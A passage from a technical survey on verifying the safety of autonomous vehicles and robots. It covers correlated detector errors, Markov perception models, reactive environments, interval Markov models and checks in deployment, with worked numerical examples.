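Kaul and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't tell us how common such errors are. But selection alone can't explain them. The nuScenes detector found 60% of cars overall. If it had an independent 40% chance of missing a car in each frame, the chance of it missing a given car in at least 38 of 40 frames would be less than one in a trillion. Even with 4,000 cars in the data, the chance of finding one such case would be about one in a billion. The researchers also count an object as missed if the detector places it more than 2 metres from its true position, so some "misses" may be position errors that a car using the detector could cope with. However, a position error that lasts 19 seconds is also persistent.

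Many other errors are brief. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, handles "detector flicker" by keeping a recently detected object in its output for up to two missed frames. Keeping it for five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated detections remained. *LSRE* (2025) describes a module that warns of dangerous driving situations. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, the module raised false alarms in 8.29% of frames, and a filter that smooths its output over time cut this to 0.98%. Most of the false alarms must have been short, since such a filter does little against long ones.

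Errors can also come in bursts. *Following the Flow* (2026) studies small-object detection with event cameras, which record changes in brightness. It measures the longest run of misses as a share of the time the object is present. Existing methods often detected an object briefly and then mostly missed it for a while.

Adding a tracker removes flicker but can make other errors last longer. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) explains that trackers with a memory can store a mistake and then rely on it in later frames. If the object leaves the picture, for example, the tracker may switch to a similar one and never switch back, and its confidence can stay high throughout. The paper's method collects signs of trouble over several frames, to distinguish lasting failures from momentary uncertainty, and then uses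 a separate vision-language model to check the tracker. On one test set, it detected 86% of persistent failures.

Even a fairly short gap in detection can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulates a car on a highway that temporarily stops detecting the vehicle ahead. Gaps of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the car had detected the vehicle again, because the controller treated it as a new object.

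### Models in which errors persist

One remedy is to add a hidden variable that keeps the same value for the whole run, such as whether the pedestrian is easy or hard to recognise. The engineer runs the fixed-state analysis once for each value, using a separate confusion matrix each time, and averages the results. As with averaging over environment states, this goes wrong if the model draws a new value at every step. The variable doesn't have to represent an identifiable condition like lighting or distance, as long as it reproduces how errors cluster.

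*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) models a sensor's detection distance directly. It predicts the distance from known conditions, adds random variation, and draws values for simulations. If a simulation draws one distance per encounter, that draw determines when the car first detects the object, and there are no per-frame error probabilities to multiply.

To estimate a hidden variable, developers need video in which they can follow each pedestrian from frame to frame. Pairs of frames are enough to detect that errors are dependent: in the example, the classifier misses both looks 9.8% of the time, instead of the 4% expected under independence. But pairs don't determine the probability of longer runs of misses. Suppose the classifier never recognises 8.3% of pedestrians and misses the others 12.8% of the time, independently on each look. The miss rates for one look and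 for two looks are the same as in the example, but the probability of ten misses in a row is 8.3% instead of 4.3%.

#### Perception models with memory

Another remedy is to let the chance of an error depend on what happened in the previous frame. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) uses a Markov chain with two states, detected and missed, so that the average miss rate and the average length of a run of misses can be set separately.

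Suppose a detector misses an object in 20% of frames, and a run of misses lasts five frames on average. After a miss, the chance of another is then 0.8, and the probability of missing ten frames in a row is 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.027. If misses were independent, the chance of another miss would still be 0.2, and a run would last 1.25 frames on average.

In their simulations of a car following another vehicle to a red light, detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough. In a scenario with a jaywalking pedestrian, the dangerous errors were brief and frequent. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame but often failed to recognise it as the same one, so it couldn't estimate the pedestrian's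 speed and didn't brake. Which errors are worse therefore depends on how the controller uses its observations.

*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) fits such chains to real recordings from nuScenes. It uses a separate chain for each of four visibility levels in each of many zones around the car, and smooths the estimates between neighbouring zones where data are scarce. The model also includes errors in position. With a camera alone, the simulated car detected a jaywalking pedestrian about as often as it did with lidar, but it came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs because of large errors in the pedestrian's estimated position.

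The sidewalk model can be given memory by storing the previous label, which only triples the number of states. But a two-state chain may still underestimate the probability of long runs of misses, because its chance of recovering is the same after every miss, while a pedestrian who is hard to recognise remains hard to recognise. Over 30 looks, the probability that all are misses is about 0.0003 under the chain with five-frame gaps and 0.008 under the mixture of easy and hard pedestrians.

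### Testing whole runs

Developers can avoid modelling dependence between frames by testing complete runs and counting how many fail. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this to check a model of a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle in a driving simulator. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability. This interval doesn't depend on whether errors within a run are independent.

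Under the model's assumptions, the chance of detection depends only on the car's current state. The model's estimates never included the true safety probability when the measured detection rates were treated as exact, but always did when the rates were given suitably wide ranges. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dependence between errors, because the ranges allow for limited data and for changes in the detection rate with distance.

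Dependence also affects those ranges, which were calculated from 181,000 images recorded in 500 other runs, or about 362 per run. The formula treats each image as a separate experiment. If the correlation between errors in the same run were 0.36, as it is for the easy and hard pedestrians, the 181,000 images would contain about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. The real correlation could be much lower, since the obstacle was always the same red car. For the same reason, these runs can't show how much detection varies between cars.

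Counting images can mislead in other tests too. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts false alarms by event, because one situation can set off several in a row. It notes that 50 minutes of test driving is too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

The disadvantage of whole-run testing is that it requires many runs. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in 1,000 runs, developers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. For one in ten million, they need about 30 million. Developers can get an equally low failure estimate by multiplying error rates from a few hundred images, but nearly all of the apparent assurance comes from assuming that the errors are independent. They also usually have to repeat whole-run tests after changing the controller, whereas a model can reuse the same error rates.

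### Comparing designs under independence

Assuming independence is easier to defend when the method is used to compare designs, which is what it does best. The baseline for tool-using agents assumed independence and ranked actions well, but it often misjudged whether they were within the limit.

With a miss rate of 0.2, the controller that stops after two "pedestrian" labels out of three raises the probability of stopping from 0.8 to 0.896 if errors are independent. If some pedestrians are harder to detect than others, the probability rises only to 0.866. The gain is about a third smaller, but the controller is still better than one that relies on a single label.

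Assuming independence is riskier when comparing two classifiers, because a developer who relies on average miss rates can choose the wrong one. Suppose classifier A has a miss rate of 0.2, averaged over the easy and hard pedestrians above, and classifier B misses every kind of pedestrian at a rate of 0.3. If the car fails only after ten misses in a row, assuming independence makes A look almost 60 times safer than B. In fact, the failure probability is 0.043 with A and about 6 in a million with B.

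When two controllers use the same classifier, a developer can simply repeat the comparison using one label throughout each run, which removes the advantage of the two-out-of-three controller. This check wouldn't reveal the mistake in comparing the two classifiers, because A would still look better, with a failure probability of 0.2 against 0.3. To compare the classifiers properly, a developer needs video that shows how often each one repeatedly misses the same pedestrian.

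## Environments that move or react to the agent

A pedestrian who is on the sidewalk when the car is fifty cells away may have left by the time it arrives, and an empty sidewalk may not stay empty. The model of Badithela and colleagues excludes both possibilities, because x_e never changes during a run. To lift this restriction, write xₜ for the environment state at step t. There are then three cases:

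- The state is fixed but unknown, so xₜ₊₁ = xₜ. An engineer can run a fixed-state analysis for every possible state, then average the results or take the lowest.
- The state changes by itself. The probabilities for xₜ₊₁ depend on xₜ but not on the agent. An example is a pedestrian who walks past without noticing the car.
- The state reacts, so the probabilities for xₜ₊₁ also depend on what the agent does. An example is a pedestrian who waits to see whether the car slows down.

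### A proof that needs the human to stay still

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) verify a robot that searches collapsed buildings for a survivor. The area is a grid of nine squares, and the robot detects the survivor only when both are in the same square. Its program sends it to one unchecked square after another until it sees the survivor or believes that the whole area is empty.

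A model checker first verifies the program alone. It checks every possible sequence of sensor reports, so the result holds however the world behaves. It proves that if the robot never believes it sees the human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square.

This result is only about the robot's beliefs. To prove that the robot finds the human, they add three premises:

1. The robot believes it sees the human exactly when the two are in the same square.
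2. The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
3. The human stays in one square forever.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the robot never sees the human. It will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares, and by premise 2 it really has, including the human's square. By premise 1 it saw the human there, which contradicts the supposition.

Without premise 3, the proof fails because the human can move between squares. Suppose the robot has checked eight squares and the human is in the ninth. As the robot enters the ninth, the human crawls into one of the other eight. The robot concludes that the area is empty and leaves, although its sensors, motors and program all worked perfectly.

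Writing down the premise that the human stays still lets a rescue team judge whether it holds. The premise is reasonable for someone trapped under rubble, but not for someone wandering through smoke. Writing it down also shows which part of the proof needs repair if the human moves. The result about the program is still true, and to complete the proof it would be enough to assume that the human never enters a square the robot has already checked. A team could ensure this by closing doors behind the robot.

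Dennis and colleagues warn that when engineers model the whole world in one program, assumptions about the environment can be buried so deeply that even the modellers may not notice them. Fixed-state analysis also assumes that the pedestrian's state does not change, but the only sign of this assumption is that the environment state has no time index.

Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, include the assumptions in the formula that the model checker tests, which has the form "assumptions imply requirement". In their example, a drone inspects pylons and must never be on the ground except at its landing site. They identify the assumptions partly from their knowledge of the drone and partly from the model checker's counterexamples.

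One assumption is that the drone's altitude drops to zero only when the drone carries out its landing action. This rules out crashes, so a proof that uses it doesn't cover a drone whose motors fail over a road. A reader can at least see this from the formula. Adding assumptions until the proof succeeds may also make them contradict each other, and the implication is then vacuously true for any drone.

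### A state that changes by itself

Suppose the environment state changes with probability 0.01 at each step, whatever the agent does, and a run lasts 50 steps. The state stays fixed for the whole run with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. If a fixed-state analysis gives a satisfaction probability of 0.99, this value applies only to the runs without a change. Overall, we can conclude only that

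P(φ) ≥ 0.605 × 0.99 ≈ 0.599.

The remaining 39.5% of runs could all fail or all succeed, so the true value may be anywhere from 0.599 to 0.994. The lower bound rises as runs get shorter, and would be 0.895 for ten steps with the same fixed-state result.

The calculation is valid only if the changes are independent of the agent. Suppose instead that a pedestrian waits for the car to stop before leaving the sidewalk. The state then stays the same only in runs where the car fails to stop. None of those runs is a success, so the bound is zero however well the car brakes.

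An engineer who knows how likely each change is can calculate the satisfaction probability exactly. The environment state becomes part of the Markov chain, so each state of the chain is a pair (s, x) of an agent state and an environment state. If T(x₁, x₂) is the probability that the environment moves from x₁ to x₂, then

The probability of moving from (s₁, x₁) to (s₂, x₂) is T(x₁, x₂) times the sum of C(y, x₁) over all labels y for which K takes the agent from s₁ to s₂.

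For an environment that reacts, T also depends on the agent's state or action. The car's chain grows from 715 states to 2,145, which is still very small for a model checker, but determining T is hard.

The simplified car shows how much a change can matter. It takes three looks at the sidewalk, stops at the first report of a pedestrian and stays stopped. With the error rates of CM 1 and a sidewalk that is empty until the pedestrian arrives, the results are:

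| When the pedestrian arrives | Probability that the car stops |
|---|---|
| Before the first look | 0.963 |
| Between the first and second looks | 0.911 |
| Between the second and third looks | 0.787 |
| After the third look | 0.488 |

In the last row, nobody was there when the car looked, so it stops only because of false reports. The resulting value, 0.488, is lower than both fixed-state values, 0.963 and 0.512, so even the minimum over all fixed states is not a lower bound once the state can change.

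The requirements may need rewriting too. The formula against needless stops forbids the car from standing in the stopping cell whenever there is no pedestrian. If a pedestrian walks away from a car that has correctly stopped, the car immediately violates the formula. This doesn't happen in fixed-state analysis because the pedestrian never leaves. A better formula would give the car a few steps to drive off.

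### Every move the environment could make

If T is unknown, an engineer can list the possible next states without assigning them probabilities and require the agent to succeed whichever one occurs. Such an environment is called non-deterministic. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) verifies agents controlled by neural networks in this kind of environment.

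In this model, the agent is a function from the environment state to an action, and it consists of networks with ReLU hidden units. The environment is a function from a state and an action to a finite set of possible next states. Since this set depends on the action, the environment can react to the agent. The networks receive the true state, so the results cover bad decisions but not perception errors.

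#### Why unlimited time makes the problem undecidable

Akintunde and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always determine whether every run of such a system eventually reaches a given condition. They show that the system can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

The symbols on each side of the machine's reading head become the digits of a number. For example, the symbols 2, 1 and 2 to the right of the head become 0.212. To move the head to the right, the system multiplies this number by ten and removes the leading 2, which leaves 0.12. The functions in the model can do this arithmetic, so an algorithm that solved the verification problem could also determine whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

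The proof works even with one starting state and an environment that has only one possible next state at each step. The undecidability therefore comes from unlimited time and exact real numbers, not from an unpredictable environment.

Limiting the number of steps restores decidability. The bounded logic has formulas such as "p holds after k steps on every path" and "p holds after k steps on some path". The general problem is still at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory (PSpace-hard), and the proven upper bound is exponential (coNExpTime). For bounded safety, meaning that nothing bad happens within k steps, the problem is coNP-complete. A violation is then easy to confirm once found, but ruling out all violations can take exponential time.

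Their software translates the question into systems of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solution to any of these systems describes a run that violates the requirement, and if none of them has a solution, the requirement holds. With three possible next states at each step, one version of the method creates 3ᵏ systems for k steps, or 729 for six steps.

#### An aircraft and its pilot

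The test case is VerticalCAS, a system of nine small networks that advises a pilot once a second to climb, descend, or avoid doing either. The unpredictability comes from the pilot, who may follow the advice with any of three accelerations.

The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another and is descending towards it, with 25 seconds left before they lose horizontal separation. They must be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds.

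If the aircraft starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, the requirement holds at each of the first six seconds, whatever the pilot chooses. At 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft can be too close at four of those seconds. At 22.5 feet per second, the software produced an example of a failure in which the networks advise a climb every second, the pilot responds with the gentlest acceleration, and the vertical distance is 97.7 feet after three seconds. There are still 22 seconds left, so the aircraft are not yet about to collide.

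This is stronger than a fixed-state result because it covers every sequence of choices in the model, but the model allows few choices. The pilot picks from three values, although the real range is continuous, and the other aircraft never changes its path. The pilot also always obeys, so the proof doesn't cover one who hesitates for two seconds.

#### Agents with memory

Agents may need memory to cope with a changing environment. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends the approach to one or more agents whose networks carry information from one step to the next, and allows requirements to be any formula of linear temporal logic. Checking a requirement over a limited number of steps is still decidable, but without that limit the problem remains undecidable in general.

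For requirements without a limit, the software uses searches that may end without an answer. To disprove "eventually p", it looks for a run that returns to an earlier combination of environment state and memory before p becomes true. The environment can repeat this loop forever, so p may never become true. To prove "always p", it looks for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state, that the system can never leave, and in which p is true everywhere.

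In one experiment, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The verification software proved that one network keeps the pole balanced forever, with each check taking less than 12 seconds. It showed that a smaller network fails, with each check taking less than 3 seconds. For a third network, two of the four checks did not finish within the 10,000-second limit.

A proof that covers unlimited time is a big improvement on one that covers six steps. However, Hosseini and colleagues replaced the curved functions in the physics with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proof applies to an approximate model of the cart. The method also scales poorly. In a test with two and four agents, computing time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

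### When pedestrians respond to the car

In *Quantifying Faulty Assumptions in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems*, Carr, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu describe one way people react to autonomous cars. A car slows down as a precaution because somebody might cross. That person thinks the car is giving way and steps into the road, so the precaution has made the crossing more likely.

When the environment reacts to the agent, engineers can learn less from recordings. Suppose they record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths and use this to set a self-driving car's safety margin. With the new margin the car drives differently, so pedestrians behave differently, and the recordings are out of date. New recordings lead to another margin, and the problem repeats. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls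 this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

Their solution is to limit how much can change at each update. They assume that a small change in the car's plan can cause only a small change in the pedestrian's path, at most β times as large. The margin for the next plan is then

new margin = margin measured under the old plan + β × change in the plan.

For example, suppose pedestrians strayed by at most 1.2 metres in 95% of runs. If the new plan changes the car's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s², and β is 0.4 metres per m/s², the new margin is 1.4 metres. The measured part of the margin comes from conformal prediction, so the guarantee holds at every update, provided the first margin was safe and β is large enough.

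The assumption about β is the weak point. A person at the kerb either steps off or waits, and a tiny difference in the car's speed could change that decision. A β large enough to cover this might require a margin so wide that the car could hardly move.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, instead repeat the cycle of driving, recording and recalculating until the margin settles. They prove that it will settle if each change in the margin leads to a smaller one. For instance, if each change is half as large as the last, an adjustment of 40 centimetres leads to further ones of 20, 10, 5 and so on. If reactions amplify the changes, the cycle may never end. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other methods based on conformal prediction. But the other agents in this set-up use planning software similar to the car's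 own, and real people may react less smoothly.

### Two cars that disagree about one pedestrian

Other cars are also part of the environment, and they make their own assumptions about it. Carr and colleagues study two cars, one behind the other, approaching a crosswalk. At each step, a pedestrian moves into or out of the crossing with probability p. Neither car is given p, so each one picks a value, treats it as correct and assumes that the other car has picked the same value. Each car then computes the best joint plan and carries out its own part.

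When the pedestrian is at the edge of the road and the front car is just before the crosswalk, the best plan is for the car to go if p is below 0.5 and stop if p is above 0.5. If both cars assume p = 0.3, both expect to go, and if both assume p = 0.8, both expect the front car to stop. They avoid hitting each other in either case.

But suppose the front car assumes 0.8 and the rear car assumes 0.3. The front car stops, and the rear car drives into it because it expected the front car to go. An engineer who checks each joint plan under its own assumption will not find this collision, because in each plan both cars use the same p. If the disagreement is reversed, the front car goes and the rear car stops, so they don't collide, although the front car may still hit the pedestrian.

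The researchers set the true p to 0.75 and calculated the probability that both cars cross safely for 100 samples of the two assumed values. The results fell into only three levels, and the highest occurred when both assumed values were on the same side of 0.5 as the true p. Assumed values of 0.55 and 0.95 would therefore give the highest probability of a safe crossing, while 0.49 and 0.51 would lead to conflicting actions. For safety, the accuracy of each car's estimate matters less than whether the two estimates lead to compatible actions.

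Similar collisions happen on real roads. Carr and colleagues point to accidents in which human drivers rear-ended autonomous cars because the road looked empty to the drivers and they didn't expect the car to brake.

Each car could in principle plan for everything the other might believe, but this problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents, and the researchers consider it completely intractable. Checking the plans that the cars will actually follow is much easier, though it requires the true model of the pedestrian, which the cars lack. An engineer combines the plans with this model to get an ordinary Markov chain. In the largest test, cars in a grid of streets had to avoid a moving construction crew, and the model had 187,522 states. Finding the plans took 5,104 seconds, and checking them together took 100.

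### Too hostile or too trusting

A worst-case environment can make it impossible for any agent to succeed. A follow-up to the aircraft study tested the same method on FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid of ice tiles, two of which are holes, from one corner to the opposite one. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves either in its chosen direction or at right angles to it. The software proved that an agent controlled by a trained network avoids the holes for at least ten steps however it slips, but the agent had no guarantee of reaching the goal in a given number of steps.

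No other network could have done better. Under the usual rules of the game, an agent that slips against the edge stays where it is, and in the starting corner this can happen whichever move the agent chooses. An adversary that picks among the three possible directions at each step can therefore keep any agent there forever. If the three directions are equally likely instead, a simple policy never falls into a hole and reaches the goal after 16.5 steps on average.

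The sidewalk has the same problem if a pedestrian can appear or vanish at any moment. If the car is standing in the stopping cell, the pedestrian can vanish, which makes the stop unnecessary. If the car is moving through the cell or has passed it, a pedestrian can appear. If the car stops earlier, it breaks the third requirement. No controller can meet all three requirements, so the analysis would reject good controllers along with bad ones.

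Engineers can make the modeled environment less adversarial by restricting it, for example by limiting how fast a pedestrian can walk. But each restriction is another assumption, like the one that the human stays still, and the proof doesn't apply to pedestrians who violate it.

In a probabilistic model, the environment isn't hostile, but the probabilities can be wrong. Suppose the sidewalk is empty when the simplified car first checks it, and a pedestrian who hasn't yet arrived does so with probability 0.01 in each of the next three intervals. The car then fails to stop for a pedestrian in about 0.8% of runs. If the true arrival probability is 0.05, it fails in about 3.8%. *When Environments Shift* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the distribution that produced the recorded movements of other agents and the unknown distribution in deployment. When people react to the car, a software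 update that changes how it drives can make the two distributions differ, even on the same street.

A worst-case analysis with generous limits on the environment is better for requirements that something must never happen, because it doesn't depend on how often people do something dangerous. It is often too strict for requirements that something should eventually happen, where a probability is more informative even if it is only approximate. On the ice, this means using a worst-case proof to check that the agent avoids the holes and an average-case probability to assess whether it reaches the goal.

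## Bounds over a set of environments and checks in deployment

An interval model is a Markov model that specifies each transition probability only as a range, a middle course between estimating a single value and assuming a fully hostile environment. It represents a set of models, one for each way of picking values from the ranges, and a model checker computes the lowest and highest satisfaction probabilities over the set. If the real system matches any model in the set, its satisfaction probability is at least the lowest value. Taking the minimum over a finite list of environment states works on the same principle, but the set of models here is infinite.

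Suppose the recognition rate of 10/15 in CM 1 came from only 15 images of pedestrians. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate is then 0.38 to 0.88. The simplified car, which needs one correct report in three looks, would stop with a probability between 0.77 and 0.998, compared with the 0.963 calculated from a single rate. If the classifier had recognised 1,000 of 1,500 pedestrians, the interval for the rate would be 0.64 to 0.69, and the probability of stopping would be between 0.954 and 0.970.

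### Finding the worst model in the set

When there are more than two labels, the ranges constrain each other because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose that, with a pedestrian on the sidewalk, the classifier reports "pedestrian" with probability 0.60 to 0.75, "object" with probability 0.10 to 0.20 and "empty" with probability 0.10 to 0.25. To find the worst case for one state of the agent, a model checker can proceed as follows:

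1. Rank the possible next states from worst to best, according to the chance of meeting the requirement from each.
2. Give every next state its lowest allowed probability.
3. Hand out the remaining probability, starting with the worst next state and filling each one up to its limit.

Here the lowest values add up to 0.80. Of the remaining 0.20, 0.15 goes to "empty" and 0.05 to "object", so the worst-case probabilities are 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. The model checker repeats this calculation for every state until the results stop changing.

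The fast car from earlier, which starts at speed 10 and has to slow down at all ten decisions, stops with probability 0.75⁹ × 0.60, or about 0.045, in the worst case. In the best case the probability is 0.90⁹ × 0.75, or about 0.29. The single value was 0.0895. The best case is about six times the worst, even though the classifier's ranges are fairly narrow, because the calculation multiplies ten of the classifier's probabilities.

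### From images to ranges

A range based only on the number of test images leaves out a second source of error. A model with finitely many states has to group distances into bins, and the detection rate usually changes within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues build what they call conservative perception models, which allow for both, in three steps:

1. Divide the distances into bins.
2. For each bin, compute a confidence interval for the average detection rate.
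3. Fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it rises or falls within each bin, and extend the interval by that amount at both ends.

In the second step, all the intervals have to be right at once. With ten bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.5%, so that the ten chances of error add up to at most 5%. Each is a Clopper–Pearson interval, which never has less than the stated confidence, however small the sample.

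One of the two case studies uses an artificial detector with a known detection rate of 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))) at a distance of x metres. This is 18% at 50 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 95% at 5 metres. Between 30 and 40 metres, the rate falls by 0.245, from 0.62 to 0.38, and averages 0.50. If the data put the average for this bin between 0.48 and 0.52, extending that range by 0.245 on each side gives 0.235 to 0.765, which is about twice as wide as it needs to be to cover the true rates. A bin from 34 to 36 metres would hold a fifth as many images and have a less certain average, perhaps 0.455 to 0.545, but its extended range would be only 0.405 to 0.595. Narrower bins therefore need less extension, but they take more data to estimate each average as precisely.

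The simulated car starts 50 metres from a stationary obstacle, travelling at 20 metres per second, and must never come within 5 metres of it. It brakes only when the detector reports the obstacle. With the artificial detector, the range of safety probabilities from the full method contained the true value at every bin width tested. Without the third step, it did so only when the bins were very small. In these tests, the range still contained the true value when the intervals were extended by only 70% of the prescribed amount.

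The other case study, the braking car in the driving simulator described earlier, showed the same pattern of results with and without the third step. The paper also tests using the fitted curve's own confidence interval instead of the bins. This worked almost perfectly for the artificial detector, whose true rates follow exactly that type of curve, but it failed for the real detector when the bins were small.

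According to the accompanying theorem, the true safety probability lies within the computed range with the chosen confidence, provided that the real detection rate varies no more within any bin than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this assumption largely held in their case studies and leave a theoretical treatment to future work. The curve can only rise or fall steadily with distance, so it would miss a sudden dip, such as where a parked van hides the obstacle for two metres. The images also came from a car moving at a steady 6 metres per second, so applying them to a car that starts at 20 metres per second and brakes hard assumes that speed does not affect detection.

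### One unknown rate or a new one at every step

A range of error rates can mean either that the classifier has one fixed rate that nobody has measured exactly, or that its rate may change from step to step within the range.

Suppose a classifier has an unknown error rate e between 0.1 and 0.3. If the rate is the same on two looks, the probability that the classifier is right on the first and wrong on the second is (1 − e) × e, which ranges from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If each look has its own rate, the lowest probability is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, with a rate of 0.3 on the first look and 0.1 on the second. The highest is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, with the rates reversed.

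Algorithms for interval models normally let the rate change at every step. Their bounds also hold for a shared rate, which stays the same at every step, because that is one of the allowed choices, but they can be wider than necessary. The two assumptions sometimes give the same bound, as with the fast car, whose worst case uses the same three probabilities at all ten decisions. The bounds differ when an error helps at one step and harms at another.

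Separate rates can also cover errors that depend on each other, provided the range at each step is wide enough to contain the error rate given everything that has happened so far. For the earlier mixture of easy and hard pedestrians, the average miss rate is 0.2, but the rate approaches 0.92 after a long run of misses. A range of 0.1 to 0.3 would therefore be wrong, however many images were used to estimate it. A range of 0.12 to 0.92 would be wide enough, but the resulting bound on the probability of ten misses in a row would be 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.43, which is ten times the true probability of 0.043.

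*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it matters that two probabilities depend on the same unknown. Two companies discharge wastewater into a river, and each can treat its water first. If only one of them does, the river's quality rises from normal to high with probability 0.5 + x, and high quality lasts another step with probability 0.75 − x, where x is the same unknown number between 0 and 0.25. The chance that the river is at high quality two steps from now is (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x), which is never below 0.375. If the two probabilities could vary separately over the same ranges, the chance could be as low as 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A company that has promised a probability of at least 0.35 can therefore show that it keeps its promise only if the analysis uses the same x in both probabilities.

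Keeping track of a shared unknown makes verification harder. Berthon and colleagues compare three versions of a basic question, which is whether the probability of reaching a target stays above (or below) a limit for every strategy and every allowed value of the unknowns:

- If every probability varies separately within its range, an algorithm from earlier work answers the question in polynomial time.
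- If a fixed number of unknowns are shared, the problem is in NP ∩ co-NP. Both "yes" and "no" answers then have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, but nobody has found a general method that finds the answer in polynomial time.
- If the number of shared unknowns is unlimited, the problem is in a class called ∀ℝ, which consists of deciding whether a statement about polynomials is true for all real values of its variables. The known algorithms can take exponential time.

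These are upper limits on the difficulty, and the researchers have not proved that the versions that look harder are harder. The advantage of separate ranges also shrinks in more complicated problems. When the question is whether a group of agents with limited memory has a strategy that works for all allowed values, the upper limit is the same for separate ranges as for a fixed number of shared unknowns.

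When there are very few shared unknowns, an engineer can get close to the exact bounds by dividing the range into slices. If we divide 0.1 to 0.3 into 20 slices and let the rate vary separately only within a slice, the bounds for "right, then wrong" become 0.089 and 0.213, close to the exact 0.09 and 0.21. This takes 20 runs of the model checker. But a full confusion matrix for three classes has six independent rates, and dividing each range into 20 slices would take 64 million runs.

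### Testing the ranges in a new environment

More data narrows a confidence interval, but only around the rate for the conditions in which the data were collected. A developer who measured TaxiNet's heading accuracy on 10,000 bright images would get a 95% interval of about 90.7% to 91.8%. That interval would be correct for bright days but far above the 54% measured in the dark.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore combine verification with a test of whether the ranges fit the place where the system will operate. Their first two steps resemble those of Cleaveland and colleagues. They build an interval model from recorded data, and a model checker computes the lowest satisfaction probability over all the models in it. The result has two levels:

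- The soundness level, 1 − α, is the confidence that the interval model contains the real system. With α = 0.05, at least 95% of the datasets that the researchers might have collected would produce a model that does.
- The satisfaction level, 1 − β, is the lowest probability, over everything the interval model contains, that a run meets the requirement.

Together they make one nested claim:

Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (the run meets the requirement) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

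A soundness level of 0.95 and a satisfaction level of 0.69 mean that we can be 95% confident that at least 69% of runs succeed. The remaining 5% is a separate risk that the model is wrong for every run, in which case the success rate could be anything.

The third step uses data from the new environment. For each state, the method starts from a uniform prior over the possible error rates and updates it with the errors observed in that state. The probability that the updated distribution assigns to the model's ranges is the conformance confidence, 1 − γ. If this confidence covers all the states together, it replaces the soundness level in the nested claim. The claim then no longer depends on whether the model was accurate for the old environment, because the method compares the new data with the ranges directly.

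Suppose the probability range for recognising a pedestrian is 0.60 to 0.75, and the classifier recognises 66 of 100 pedestrians on a new street. The true rate there has about an 87% probability of being within the range. If the classifier recognises only 45 of 100, that probability is about 0.1%. It would also be close to zero if the classifier recognised 90 of 100, although the car would then be safer than the model predicts. A low conformance confidence therefore means that the old guarantee doesn't carry over, but the system may still be safe.

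A guarantee for the whole system needs the ranges to be right in all the states that matter, but some states may have so little data that the lowest confidence is close to zero. Peper and colleagues instead report the median confidence over all states. The median is good for detecting that something has changed, but it isn't the confidence in the nested claim. If ten states each have an independent 70% chance of conforming, the chance that all ten do is under 3%, and the experiments have hundreds of states.

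#### A waypoint and a mountain

In the first experiment, an agent moves across a square 12 units wide towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. It has to come within 2 units of the waypoint in 100 steps without hitting the barriers on two sides. The researchers divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The satisfaction level was 0.69 for an agent starting in the far corner and 0.84 for one starting close to the waypoint.

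They then tested the agent in 14 environments, with 1,000 runs in each. Four had the same conditions as the original, and in the other ten a constant error shifted the estimates:

| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Median conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four tests) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Shifted by 2.45 to 3.00 units (ten tests) | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.00 |

The check separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because even the smallest shift was larger than the 2-unit radius that counts as reaching the waypoint. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't tell whether those environments were inside or outside the model. A developer would most need the check for these smaller shifts, since a shift that causes half of all runs to fail is hard to overlook without it. Confidence was also rather low in the unchanged environments,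 where the median never reached 80%.
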